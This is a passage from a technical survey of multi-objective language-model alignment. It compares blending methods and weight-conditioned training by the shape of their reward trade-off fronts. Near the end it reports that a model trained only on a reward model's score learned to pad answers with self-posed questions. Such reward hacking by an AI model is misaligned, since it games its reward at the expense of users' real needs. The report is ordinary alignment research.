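Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, blend the networks themselves. They start from one pretrained network and tune a separate copy on each reward. With two rewards, this gives two sets of parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. For any λ between 0 and 1 they compute

θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

for every parameter, load the result into the network and score its responses. Sweeping λ traces a curve from one single-reward model to the other. The two training runs stay fixed, including their KL coefficient and their length, and nothing optimizes the points in between. A user then tries several values of λ on sample prompts and keeps the one that does best by their own standard.

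Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks normally produces a network that performs poorly. Rame and colleagues attribute the success of their method to the shared starting point, which keeps θ₁ and θ₂ close together. They show that the averaged network's output is then roughly the average of the two networks' outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between θ₁ and θ₂.

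Their first working hypothesis is that, on every reward, the blended model scores at least as well as the same blend of the two models' scores. In rescaled coordinates this means x ≥ 1 − λ and y ≥ λ. Adding the two conditions gives x + y − 1 ≥ 0, so the chord gap is zero or more. The hypothesis is a little stricter than requiring a nonnegative chord gap. For example, a model at (0.9, 0.2) with λ = 0.5 has a gap of +0.1 but fails because its second score is below 0.5. Both conditions can hold even when the front has a local dent.

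A second hypothesis is that the blends cover the whole front. Since nobody knows the true front of a language model, Rame and colleagues test this by comparing the blends with models retrained on weighted sums of the rewards.

They also give a theory of why the curve should bulge. Suppose each reward falls with the square of the distance from its best parameters, and tuning has found those parameters. Moving a fraction λ of the way from θ₁ to θ₂ then lowers the first reward by λ² of its range and leaves the second reward below its best by (1 − λ)² of its range. The rescaled scores are 1 − λ² and 1 − (1 − λ)², so the chord gap is 2λ(1 − λ), which is +0.5 at the midpoint. Any two quadratic rewards give exactly this curve.

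The bulge follows from the assumption that each reward has leveled off at its own endpoint. This may not hold, because a KL penalty or a short training run can stop a model while its reward is still rising. If both rewards peak on the same line but half a segment beyond their endpoints, the midpoint gap drops to +0.25. If the peaks are very far away, the curve is almost straight.

Rame and colleagues also bound how far the blends fall short of the true optimum. The bound depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures along any parameter. Suppose each single-reward model scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. For a user who weights the two rewards equally, the best blend scores 0.75, while the true optimum could be as high as 0.78 if M is 2 and 0.92 if M is 10. An interpolated curve can therefore bulge outward and still lie well inside the true front.

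### The LLaMA experiments

The language experiments used LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023. Rame and colleagues tuned small adapters on it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The five tasks were summarizing Reuters news, summarizing Reddit posts, answering Stack Exchange questions, writing movie reviews and acting as a helpful assistant. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and another scored faithfulness to the source. For the other tasks, they took pairs of reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both models in each pair score answers for adequacy but differ in architecture and training.

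The blended curves lay above the straight line between the single-reward models, so the fronts for these pairs bulge outward. They also passed through the point for a model retrained on the average of the two rewards. For the two summarization tasks, Rame and colleagues retrained models across the range of weights and found that blending and retraining gave fronts of similar shape. They measured hypervolume as the area between the curve and an ideal point, so a lower value is better. On Reuters news, blending scored 0.367 and retraining scored 0.340, which makes blending about 8% worse. On Reddit posts, blending was slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186. Blending still worked when they doubled the training time on Reuters news.

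These tests were fairly easy. On three of the five tasks, the two reward models judged the same quality, so they probably conflicted little. The summaries were also only 16 to 32 tokens long. Experiments with images suggest that the choice of rewards matters a lot. In image captioning, interpolation did better than retraining when the two rewards were similar measures of word overlap, but worse when one of them was METEOR, which conflicted with the others. In image generation, results got worse after Rame and colleagues added a safety score that conflicted with image quality. They expect interpolation to do worse still on directly opposed rewards, because the tuned parameters end up further apart.

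The image experiments also showed two problems with the measured curves. In captioning, adding a model retrained at equal weights to the blend raised the front, so the original blends had missed points that the network could reach. In image generation, a blend with λ of 0.1 or 0.2 beat one of the single-reward models on that model's own reward, so that model was not the true end of the front and a chord drawn from it was too low.

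### Combining next-token predictions

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), Shi and colleagues' method from the last section, multiplies the tuned models' next-token probabilities without changing their parameters. When the weights given to the models sum to one, this is the same as taking a weighted average of their *logits*, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The models must share a vocabulary but can have different architectures. They must all run at once, which takes more memory.

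The sweep changes the weights but keeps the tuned models, and the β they were trained with, fixed. If each model is optimal for its own reward, multiplying the probabilities of whole responses gives exactly the tilted policy for the chosen weights at that β. MOD approximates this one token at a time, so its raw curve should be close to the fixed-β curve of the last section. That curve is straight for Gaussian rewards, dented for rare qualities and bulging for rewards near a ceiling, so the method itself does not favor a bulge. Interpolating the tuned parameters gives nearly the same result as MOD when the parameters are close together, and exactly the same result when the models differ only in a final linear layer.

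Shi and colleagues tested MOD on Llama 2 7B with eleven weightings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and scored responses to 2,000 prompts. For Reddit summaries, with summary quality and faithfulness as the rewards, MOD's front was generally above those of interpolation and retraining. For the assistant task, they tested each pair of rewards from helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. MOD clearly beat interpolation on all three pairs but did worse than retraining on harmlessness and humor. In a safety experiment on Alpaca-7B, they used DPO to train one model to give better answers and another to give safer ones. MOD generally beat interpolation and did slightly worse than a DPO-based method that retrains for each weight.

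In theory, no blend can beat a fully trained model on the KL-penalized objective. When MOD beats retraining on raw reward, either the retrained models had not reached their optimum or the blend had moved further from the reference model. Since MOD's KL divergence is unknown, the plots do not show which explanation applies.

### A nearly flat front

For the reward pairs, Shi and colleagues report which method's curve is higher, but this does not show whether the curves bulge. For all three rewards together, they tabulate the average scores at ten weightings, so the shape can be calculated.

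The single-reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor score (1.91, −1.15, −0.44), (−0.83, 1.62, 0.61) and (−0.11, 0.45, 1.64) on those rewards, in the same order. With three rewards, the chord becomes the plane through these three points. At weights of about 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14, all three models have the same weighted score, 0.355. A blend that scores higher at those weights lies above the plane, on a bulge, and one that scores lower lies below it, in a dent. The table gives the difference from 0.355 as the height above the plane. The last three columns give the weighted score at each row's weights.

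| Weights | Height, MOD | Height, interpolation | Score, MOD | Score, interpolation | Score, best single-reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | +0.02 | +0.01 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
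| Equal | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | −0.01 | +0.03 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | +0.04 | +0.04 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | +0.04 | +0.05 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | +0.04 | +0.04 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 |

All twenty blends lie within 0.05 of the plane through the three single-reward models, which differ by 2.74 points on helpfulness. The front is almost flat, with a hint of a bulge toward the helpful end. Only one blend falls below the plane. Sending 36.5% of prompts to the helpful model, 53.5% to the harmless one and 10% to the humorous one would beat it by about 0.01 on each reward. Distances this small could be noise. They all depend on the same three single-reward models, so an error in one model's scores would shift them together.

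Linear weights on raw rewards work poorly when the front is flat. In every row, one of the single-reward models has a higher weighted score than both blends. At equal weights, MOD scores 0.44 and interpolation scores 0.39, which is the 12.8% improvement that Shi and colleagues highlight, but the humor model alone scores 0.66. A blend beats the single-reward models only when the weights are close to those at which these models tie. For example, with a weight of 0.14 on humor, the interpolated model from the 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 row beats all three only if the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.45 and 0.50.

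MOD approximates the policy that scores best after the KL penalty, not the one with the best raw score, so this doesn't mean the blends failed.

The front is flat, and MOD and interpolation both sit about 0.02 above the plane on average, so they differ mostly in which point on the front a given weighting produces. At equal weights, MOD gives (0.15, 0.50, 0.67) and interpolation gives (0.49, 0.22, 0.46). MOD scores higher there because it trades helpfulness for harmlessness and humor.

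Blending models with different skills gave a front with a very different shape. Shi and colleagues combined a 13-billion-parameter assistant with a 7-billion-parameter coding model and tested the blends on grade-school math and programming. The assistant scored 45.5 on math and 26.2 on programming, and the coding model scored 33 and 41.7. The even blend scored 47.5 and 36.6, a chord gap of +0.83. Two uneven blends had gaps of +0.40 and +0.70. Math and programming problems are different prompts, so a model can improve on one without getting worse on the other. In the reward experiments, the rewards score the same response, so raising one can lower another.

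### Dents that come from the blend

Shi and colleagues prove that interpolation can miss the optimal policy, using a two-layer network with three possible responses. Each single-reward model stores its preference partly in each layer. Averaging the parameters shrinks both layers, and since the network multiplies the layers together, the preference shrinks twice.

A version with two rewards shows the effect on the front. Suppose the reference model gives each of three responses the same probability, β is 1, and each reward gives one point to a different response. Each single-reward model then gives its rewarded response a probability of 0.576 and each other response 0.212. At equal weights, the optimal policy adds 0.5 to the logits of both rewarded responses, which gives each a probability of 0.384. The averaged network adds only 0.25, which gives each a probability of 0.360. The chord gap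 is −0.06 for the optimal policy and −0.19 for the averaged network, so averaging accounts for about two-thirds of the averaged network's gap.

In this example, the interpolated model is the optimal policy for twice the β. Giving each network a coefficient of 0.71 would restore the original β, but Rame and colleagues require the coefficients to sum to one, and the proof relies on that constraint. In a real network with dozens of layers, interpolation might do more than raise the effective β, so simple rescaling may not be enough.

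Shi and colleagues also changed an interpolated front without changing either model's behavior. They tuned two T5-Large models, one for relevance and one for factuality. Attention layers multiply two of their parameter matrices together, so reversing the sign of both leaves every output the same. Interpolation had been comparable to MOD, but it fell noticeably behind after they reversed these signs in the last two layers of one model. The policies and rewards had not changed, so the drop came entirely from averaging the parameters. Models tuned from the same starting point are unlikely to differ in this way by accident, but the test shows that an interpolated front depends on more than the rewards.

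Errors in the models that MOD combines carry over to the blend. Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss for a blend of whole-response probabilities. If each model's log-probabilities are within L of its own optimum and its KL divergence from the reference model is at most C, the blend's penalized score, divided by β, is at most 2·exp(C)·L below the best possible. For C = 1 and L = 0.1, the bound is 0.54. L is the largest error over all possible responses, so it is hard to measure and could be large for a model that has trained only briefly.

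A developer who finds a dent in a blended front can check its cause by retraining one model at the reward weights where the dent is deepest. If the retrained model reaches the chord at a similar KL divergence, the blending caused the dent. If it gets the same rewards as the blended model, the cause is the rewards, the penalty or the training.

### Guiding a frozen model

GenARM, a later method from 2025, keeps the main model frozen and trains a separate *autoregressive reward model* for each reward. This is a language model whose log-probability for each next token serves as that token's reward. During generation, GenARM multiplies the main model's next-token probability by each reward model's probability raised to the power of that reward's weight divided by β. As with MOD, the sweep changes the weights while β stays fixed, so the same front shapes are possible.

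Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PARM* that separately trained reward models can conflict when a decoder combines them. They replace these models with a single reward model that takes the weight on each reward as an input. At each training step, they draw random weights, compute a preference loss for each reward and minimize the weighted sum of the losses.

One comparison of four methods on helpfulness and harmlessness used Alpaca-7B and eleven weightings. The hypervolumes, where higher is better, were 70 for parameter interpolation, 90 for MOD, 99 for GenARM and 113 for PARM. GenARM's points fell in clusters with gaps between them, while PARM's were spread evenly along the front. GenARM and PARM used the same main model and linear weights, so GenARM's separate training explains the gaps better than a dent in the front that linear weights cannot reach. The hypervolumes do not show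 whether any of the four fronts bulges outward.

Lin and colleagues also measured how well users do when they set their weights and accept the result. They computed each model's weighted score using the weights that produced it, then averaged over the weightings. Interpolation scored 1.40, MOD 2.15, GenARM 0.80 and PARM 2.59. GenARM covered more area than interpolation and MOD but had the lowest average score, so its weights often led to the wrong part of the front. A user who tried all eleven models and picked the best one, as Rame and colleagues recommend for interpolation, would lose less.

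When 7-billion-parameter reward models guided a 65-billion-parameter model, PARM's lead over GenARM in hypervolume fell from 14% to 6%. With three rewards (helpfulness, harmlessness and humor) and a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model guiding Llama 2 7B Chat, PARM's hypervolume was 82, compared with 44 for GenARM and 43 for a version of MOD. Separate training may reduce hypervolume more with three rewards than with two, although these experiments also used different models.

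Artificial problems with known fronts show that a gap in coverage can easily be mistaken for a dent in the front. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain et al., 2026) uses a toy task in which the prompt and the answer are both numbers between 0 and 1. The paper trained some DPO policies on labels from one reward, some on pairs where both rewards agreed, and some on labels from a weighted sum of the rewards. All of them missed large parts of the front, while a policy that maximized one reward subject to a minimum on the other came close to the front.

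The task has two versions, whose fronts have different shapes. In one, the rewards for prompt x and answer y are eˣ + √y − y and −sin x − y². For a given prompt, only answers between 0 and 0.25 are worth considering, and both rewards are concave in y, so the front bulges outward and every point on it maximizes some weighted sum of the rewards. A policy trained at one setting of the weights covers only a small part of this front, but a full sweep of the weights could cover the rest.

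In the other version, the rewards are (x + y)² and log((1 + x)/(1 + y)). Both curve upward in y, so every weighted sum is highest at y = 0 or y = 1. With x = 0.5, the answer y = 0.5 scores (1.0, 0) and has a chord gap of −0.21. The front has a true dent there for policies that always give the same answer, but a policy that answers y = 1 40% of the time and y = 0 otherwise averages (1.05, 0.13), which is better on both rewards.

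## Fronts measured by training toward chosen weights

Blending produces the models in the middle of the front without training them, so a dent there may come from the blending itself. Training a model directly toward each compromise rules out this explanation. But some training designs tend to give smooth curves and others ragged or clumped ones, whatever the true front looks like.

### How far helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

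Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on some prompts and not on others. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, give the example of a user who asks for help lowering their taxes. Suggesting tax evasion is helpful but harmful, while suggesting a move to a country with lower taxes is harmless but of little use to most people. A request for a pancake recipe creates no such conflict, so a front averaged over many prompts depends on how many of them are risky. Zhong and colleagues also found that the starting model matters. Open chat models had already had so much safety training that they were hard to steer toward helping with hazardous requests, so the experiments started from base models tuned on general instructions.

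The formulas for tilted policies relate the length of the front to how strongly the rewards conflict. Suppose both rewards have the same variance V among a policy's responses and a correlation of ρ, and that V and ρ change little during the sweep. Going from one single-reward model to the other at a fixed β then changes each average reward by V(1 − ρ)/β. The front is three times as long at a correlation of −0.5 as at +0.5, and it shrinks to a point at +1. Its slope is −1 at every correlation below +1. A strong conflict is therefore a reason to expect a long front, but not a reason to expect a dent in it.

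Both rewards can also improve before they start to conflict. Zhong and colleagues compared the scores of a Llama 1 model before and after tuning and found that both distributions had shifted upward, whatever the reward weights. Under the tilt formulas, tuning for helpfulness alone raises harmlessness only if the two scores are positively correlated on average over the course of tuning. The shift may also occur because the tuned model shares most of its adapter across all reward weights, so some harmlessness training could carry over to the weights that favor helpfulness.

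### One training run per weighting

The standard method is multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF). The developer trains a separate policy for each choice of reward weights, so eleven weightings require eleven training runs.

MODPO, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims for the same policies using pairs of better and worse responses. Mukherjee and colleagues describe it as DPO with extra margin terms. These terms follow from the formula for the optimal policy. With a weight *w* on helpfulness, the optimal policy's log-probability ratio to the reference model, multiplied by β, equals *w* × helpfulness + (1 − *w*) × harmlessness, plus a constant for the prompt. Solving for helpfulness gives the difference in helpfulness between two responses as

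(β × D − (1 − *w*) × S)/*w*,

where D is the difference between their log-probability ratios and S is the difference between their harmlessness scores. The method fits this expression to the helpfulness labels and takes S from a harmlessness reward model.

Suppose *w* is 0.5 and the more helpful of two responses is one point less harmless. For a policy that has not yet moved from the reference model, D is 0 and the expression equals +1, which corresponds to a 73% chance that people mark this response as the more helpful one. If they do so 73% of the time, training does not move the policy, because the gain in helpfulness cancels the loss in harmlessness.

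Separate runs tend to give ragged curves because each run has its own random seed and stops at its own distance from the optimum. One poor run between two good ones looks like a dent in the front. In MODPO, dividing by *w* also makes the loss steeper as *w* falls, so the same learning rate may not bring every run equally close to its optimum.

The order of the points helps to detect such errors. According to the formulas, when the rewards conflict, so that their covariance is negative, raising the weight on helpfulness always raises average helpfulness and lowers average harmlessness, whether the curve bulges or dents. Two points in the wrong order on a measured curve must therefore come from training error or noise.

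### One model that takes the weights as input

A conditioned model needs only one training run, in which the weights change from batch to batch. The methods differ in how they feed the weights to the network.

Zhong and colleagues put the user's reward weights inside a low-rank adapter. For two rewards, the adapter for each parameter matrix is a sum of ten rank-one matrices, each multiplied by a strength. Eight of the strengths are the same for every user, and the other two are the user's weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, multiplied by a learned scale. Changing the weights therefore moves every parameter along a straight line between the helpful model and the harmless one, as in parameter interpolation, but training covers the whole line instead of only its two ends.

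A network's outputs change gradually along such a line, so the measured curve will usually be smooth. If the true front had a dent, an exact sweep would jump across it at the critical weight. This conditioned model can only change gradually, so it would produce points in between.

Rewards-in-Context (RiC), from Yang and colleagues, trains a model without reinforcement learning. It adds the measured rewards of each example response to the prompt and trains the model to produce that response. RiC then converts a user's weights into target scores for the prompt. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, when there are two rewards, any reward with a weight of at least 0.5 gets the highest score as its target. Below 0.5, the target falls linearly to the lowest score at a weight of zero. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the target for the first reward is 60% of the way from the lowest score to the highest,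 and the target for the second is the highest score.

If we rescale both ranges to run from 0 to 1, the requests go from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and then to (1, 0). The request at equal weights is (1, 1), which has a chord gap of +1 that no model can reach when the rewards conflict. The model's response depends on how it generalizes to a combination of rewards that few of its training examples had. RiC also never maximizes a weighted sum, so a dent in its curve is weak evidence about the front.

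Multi-Objective Control (MOC), the method in *One Model for All*, puts the weights at the start of the prompt and trains with PPO on two terms. The first is the usual weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL penalty. The second pulls the average rewards toward the weights, so weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give target normalized scores of 0.3 and 0.7. This second term is dropped when the mean squared error falls below 0.1, which allows an error of about 0.32 on each reward.

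All of these targets lie on the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). If training followed only the pull toward the targets and could reach the line, the measured front would be straight and evenly spaced for any pair of rewards. The weighted sum pushes the points outward from that line. The smooth, well-ordered curves that MOC produces therefore come partly from the training method.

*One Model for All* also places Conditional Language Policy, a 2024 framework from Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, in this family. This reinforcement learning method takes a numerical weight vector and combines the rewards linearly, as MORLHF does.

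### Four sets of experiments

Two other methods train toward several rewards without letting a user choose the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues train several policies together to cover as much of the front as possible. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) train toward a single compromise with a method called PAMA.

| Source | Models | Rewards | Weightings | Plotted values |
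|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Llama 1 and Llama 2, 7B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 11 | Average reward scores |
| *One Model for All* | Llama 2 7B, with checks on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 | Helpfulness with humor or with harmlessness | 11, but 5 for separate runs | Average normalized reward scores |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | OPT-350m and OPT-6.7B | Pairs and triples of qualities, including humor and faithfulness | 5 for pairs | Average reward scores for each group of prompts |
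| He and Maghsudi | GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B | Length with sentiment, humor or harmlessness | No sweep | Reward scores during training |

None of the four papers subtracts the KL penalty from the scores it plots, so these curves could have a dent even if the policies were optimal. Jiang and colleagues report results with and without the penalty. Their summarization runs used PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 at six weights.

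The three papers that include fronts show the shapes only in figures. Their tables contain summary scores but not the coordinates of the points, so a chord gap can't be calculated for any of these fronts.

### A retrained front is not an upper bound

Zhong and colleagues ran their main comparison on Llama 1, with eleven evenly spaced weightings. Their conditioned model gave a smoother and much better front than parameter interpolation (hypervolume 915 against 517). It also outperformed eleven models trained separately, one for each weighting. They repeated the comparison with interpolation on Llama 2, using three random seeds. The conditioned model did better than interpolation each time, and they describe its fronts as having "smooth convex shapes".

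Here another model outperformed the separately trained models, which researchers commonly treat as the best that any method could do. As when MOD beat retraining, the separate runs may have stopped short of their optima, or the better model may have moved further from the reference model. Zhong and colleagues suggest that training on many weightings at once lets progress on one reward help with the other. That fits the first explanation but doesn't prove it.

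Any point that a method reaches is attainable, so a measured front is a lower bound on the true one. Falling short in the middle of the front looks like a dent, while falling short at the ends lowers the chord between them and looks like a bulge. Zhong and colleagues partly guarded against false bulges by sampling the two single-reward weightings more often during training.

The same applies to the summarization results of Rame and colleagues, where interpolation matched retraining. Both could have been well inside the true front.

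Zhong and colleagues also plotted the front at several stages of training on the same task. The model learned harmlessness quickly and helpfulness later, and at first some weightings gave models that were dominated by those from other weightings. The front became broad and convex only toward the end of training.

The developers also replaced the adapter's learned scale on the weights with a fixed one, and every value they tried, from 1 down to 0.00001, gave a much worse front.

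A third comparison, with DPO, plots accuracies instead of average rewards. Each accuracy is the share of labeled pairs for which tuning raised the better response's probability by a larger factor than the worse one's. The coin-flip argument doesn't apply here, because if one policy ranks a pair correctly and another ranks it wrongly, a mixture of the two ranks it either correctly or wrongly, not half correctly. We therefore can't infer anything about the front of average rewards from dents or bulges in a front of accuracies.

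### Hypervolume and the number of weightings

*One Model for All* compares MOC with three other methods and uses Kendall's tau to check whether the rewards follow the weights. Tau is the share of pairs of points in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The last column of the table gives the number of misordered pairs for humor and helpfulness, calculated from tau.

| Method | Weightings | Hypervolume, humor and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Pairs out of order |
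|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 11 | 14.18 | 10.22 | 0 of 55 |
| RiC | 11 | 6.69 | 9.26 | 6 of 55 |
| Separate runs (MORLHF) | 5 | 6.77 | 9.05 | 0 of 10 |
| Parameter interpolation | 11 | 6.10 | 8.91 | 0 of 55 |

The separate runs had fewer points, which lowers their hypervolume even if they lie on an equally good front. On a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with the reference point at (0, 0), eleven evenly spaced points cover an area of 0.45, while points at the five weights used for the separate runs cover 0.37. The extra points alone therefore raise the hypervolume by 22%. With the reference point at (−1, −1), the areas are 3.45 and 3.37, a difference of only 2%.

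On harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume is 13% higher than that of the separate runs, so some of the difference could come from the number of points. On humor and helpfulness, it is more than twice as high, a difference far too large for the number of points to explain.

The size of a lead also depends on the reference point. A second test used weights not seen in training and a reference point of (−3, −3). Across four random sets of these weights, MOC's hypervolume for humor and helpfulness was 2% to 21% higher than RiC's, compared with 112% in the table. The first test probably used a reference point closer to the front, because RiC's hypervolume rose from 6.7 to more than 16 in the second. The paper instead attributes the difference in hypervolumes to the unseen weights covering less of the front, but less coverage should lower a hypervolume.

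The paper's comparison with MODPO is even less informative about fronts. It trained MODPO only at equal weights, because of the compute required, and reports a hypervolume of 3.7 for MODPO and 10.2 for MOC. The MODPO figure is the area of the rectangle dominated by one model, while the MOC figure covers eleven models.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, removed MOC's pull toward the targets. Trained only to maximize the weighted sum of rewards, the conditioned model had a hypervolume of 6.3 and a tau of 0.56, so 12 of its 55 pairs were out of order. The full method reached a hypervolume of 10.9 with one pair out of order on helpfulness and harmlessness. The misordered pairs point to poor training, because an exact sweep of linear weights would keep the points in order even if the front had a dent.

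With three rewards (harmlessness, helpfulness and humor), MOC's rewards followed the weights less closely. Tau was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humor and 0.51 for helpfulness, each still higher than RiC's. A model's helpfulness also depends on how the remaining weight is divided between harmlessness and humor, so even an exact sweep need not give a tau of 1.

### Training for coverage or for one compromise

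Mukherjee and colleagues train five policies at once, which share one network except for the last layer, to maximize their joint hypervolume. Unlike a weighted sum, this objective can favor a model inside a dent. In the earlier example of a helpful model at (2.0, 0.4) and a harmless one at (0.8, 1.6), adding the dented model at (1.3, 0.9) increases the hypervolume by 0.25. The coordinates used in training, however, are log-likelihoods of example responses, each weighted by the response's reward, rather than the rewards themselves.

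The paper's linear baseline maximizes the log-likelihood of the example responses, with each response's term multiplied by its weighted reward. For one prompt, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its frequency in the data times its weighted reward. This policy is exactly a mixture of the two single-reward policies, so sweeping the weights traces the chord, with a gap of zero, for any two rewards. Over many prompts, the mixing share varies, so the curve can leave the chord. A nearly straight front from this method would come mostly from the training objective.

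The evaluation method is also a problem. Mukherjee and colleagues sort 200 prompts into groups of similar ones, plot each policy's average score on each group, and draw the front as the outer edge of all these points. Suppose policy A scores (0.3, 0.9) on one group and (1.0, 0.2) on another of the same size, and policy B scores (0.2, 1.0) and (0.9, 0.3). The plotted front runs from (0.2, 1.0) to (1.0, 0.2), with a gap in the middle. But over all the prompts, the policies average (0.65, 0.55) and (0.55, 0.65), which lie in that gap. The plots therefore reflect differences between prompts as much as differences between policies, and their dents and bulges reveal little about the choice that a developer faces.

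The results also varied with the model and the training data. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the hypervolume method beat both RiC and the linear baseline on the 350-million-parameter model, but only the linear baseline on the 6.7-billion-parameter model. When the smaller model received extra training on its own best responses, no method's front was entirely above another's.

PAMA, He and Maghsudi's method, uses PPO's *advantage*, which measures how much better a token turned out than expected. It sets negative advantages to zero, then chooses the reward weights that make the combined advantage as small as possible. If a token has an advantage of 0.4 on humor and 0 on length, all the weight goes to length and the token has no effect. If the advantages are 0.4 and 0.1, the combined advantage is 0.1. So when this rule applies token by token, the policy learns only from tokens that are better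 than expected on every reward.

Such training improves both rewards together and can stop once that is no longer possible. The paper proves that it converges to a *Pareto stationary* point, where no small change to the parameters improves every reward at once. Such a point can lie inside a dent in the front, and the user has no weight to adjust to move it. The main experiments show how the rewards rise during training for only one compromise per pair of rewards, so they contain no front whose shape could be judged.

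### Uneven spacing on a front without a dent

The uneven steps that Jiang and colleagues found in the treasure problem also appear in a small example whose front has no dent. A prompt has only two possible answers, one that complies and one that refuses. Helpfulness is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, harmlessness is the reverse, and the reference model complies half the time. The two average rewards always add up to 1, so every policy lies on a straight line. The table gives the average helpfulness of the optimal policy.

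| Weight on helpfulness | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

With β = 1, the steps between points are nearly equal. With β = 0.1, eight of the eleven points lie within 0.02 of one end or the other, and the steps on either side of the middle point are 0.38 long. At this lower β, every policy that complies between 10% and 90% of the time needs a weight between 0.39 and 0.61. On a plot, the gaps could easily be mistaken for regions that linear weights can't reach.

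*One Model for All* includes an experiment close to the limit of no penalty. At each of 200 steps, an agent either fishes or gathers wood, and it succeeds half the time. The expected catch and the expected wood always add up to 100, so the true front is a straight line. In nine separate PPO runs with linear weights from 0.1 to 0.9, one of the two rewards dominated. As in the earlier example with two actions, unequal weights on a straight front select one end, so an agent that only gathers wood can be maximizing the weighted reward exactly. The paper presents the result as a weakness of linear weights, which it is for a user who wants control over the trade-off.

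Scores for the spread of the points can be higher when the points are clumped. *One Model for All* measures diversity by the average distance between all pairs of points. On a front of length 1, eleven evenly spaced points have an average distance of 0.40. With six points at one end and five at the other, the average rises to 0.55. The average also depends on the number of points, and five evenly spaced points on the same front have an average distance of 0.50.

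The base model can also affect how evenly the points are spaced. The conditioned model of Zhong and colleagues had better sparsity than interpolation on Llama 1 (2,759 against 7,393), but worse sparsity on Llama 2.

A true dent in the penalized scores also leaves an empty stretch, because an exact sweep jumps across it, so a plotted point that lies in a dent must have another cause. The finer sweep described earlier shows whether an empty stretch comes from uneven spacing or a true dent. New points land inside the gap if the spacing is uneven, and on one side or the other if there is a true dent.

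Individual answers change unevenly too. Zhong and colleagues show their conditioned model's answers to a question about stealing cars at five evenly spaced weights on helpfulness, and most of the change happens between the first two. The model refuses at 0 and lists several methods at 0.25. From 0.5 to 1, the answers use much of the same wording, with more detail and some advice on prevention.

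## Fronts between quality and response length

Scoring helpfulness or humor usually takes a trained network, but an answer's length is just its token count. Length is also unusually easy to control through training. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to keep its answers within set length ranges. The mean length fell within the range every time, and helpfulness still improved. A sweep toward brevity can therefore run from very long answers to almost empty ones, a range wide enough to show bends in the front that a narrower sweep would miss.

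Quality reward models also tend to score longer answers higher. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), this happens even when the extra text makes an answer no more correct or helpful. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a model trained only on a reward model's score learned to write extra questions and then answer them. The developers countered this with a length penalty and a larger KL coefficient. The bias toward length puts the rewards for helpfulness and brevity in conflict, which lengthens the front between them.

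### Saturation and minimum length

Suppose the quality of an answer rises with its length and then levels off, so that each extra token adds less than the one before. Given any two policies that each use a fixed answer length for each prompt, a third policy can use the average of their lengths on each prompt. Its average length is halfway between theirs, and its quality on every prompt is at least the average of theirs. The best average quality is therefore a concave function of average length, so the front between quality and brevity bulges outward.

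For example, let quality be 1 − exp(−length/100). A 100-token answer scores 0.63 and a 400-token answer scores 0.98. If the ends of the front are an empty answer and a 400-token answer, the 100-token answer has a chord gap of +0.39.

The argument fails if answers below some minimum length are useless. Suppose the first 80 tokens add nothing and quality then rises along the same curve. A 60-token answer is no better than an empty one, and its chord gap is −0.15. Quality per token peaks at about 185 tokens, so a penalty proportional to length, whatever its weight, selects either an empty answer or one at least that long.

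This dent belongs to a single prompt, and averaging over prompts can remove it. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) assumes an extreme form of minimum length, where a model solves a problem if it uses at least a certain number of tokens and fails otherwise. Suppose three problems need 40, 50 and 60 tokens. If the model spends the same length on all of them, accuracy stays at zero until 40 tokens and reaches 100% at 60, which is a deep dent. If it can skip problems, it can solve the shortest one at an average of about 13 tokens per problem, two at an average of 30 and all three at an average of 50. This front bulges because each further problem needs more tokens than the last.

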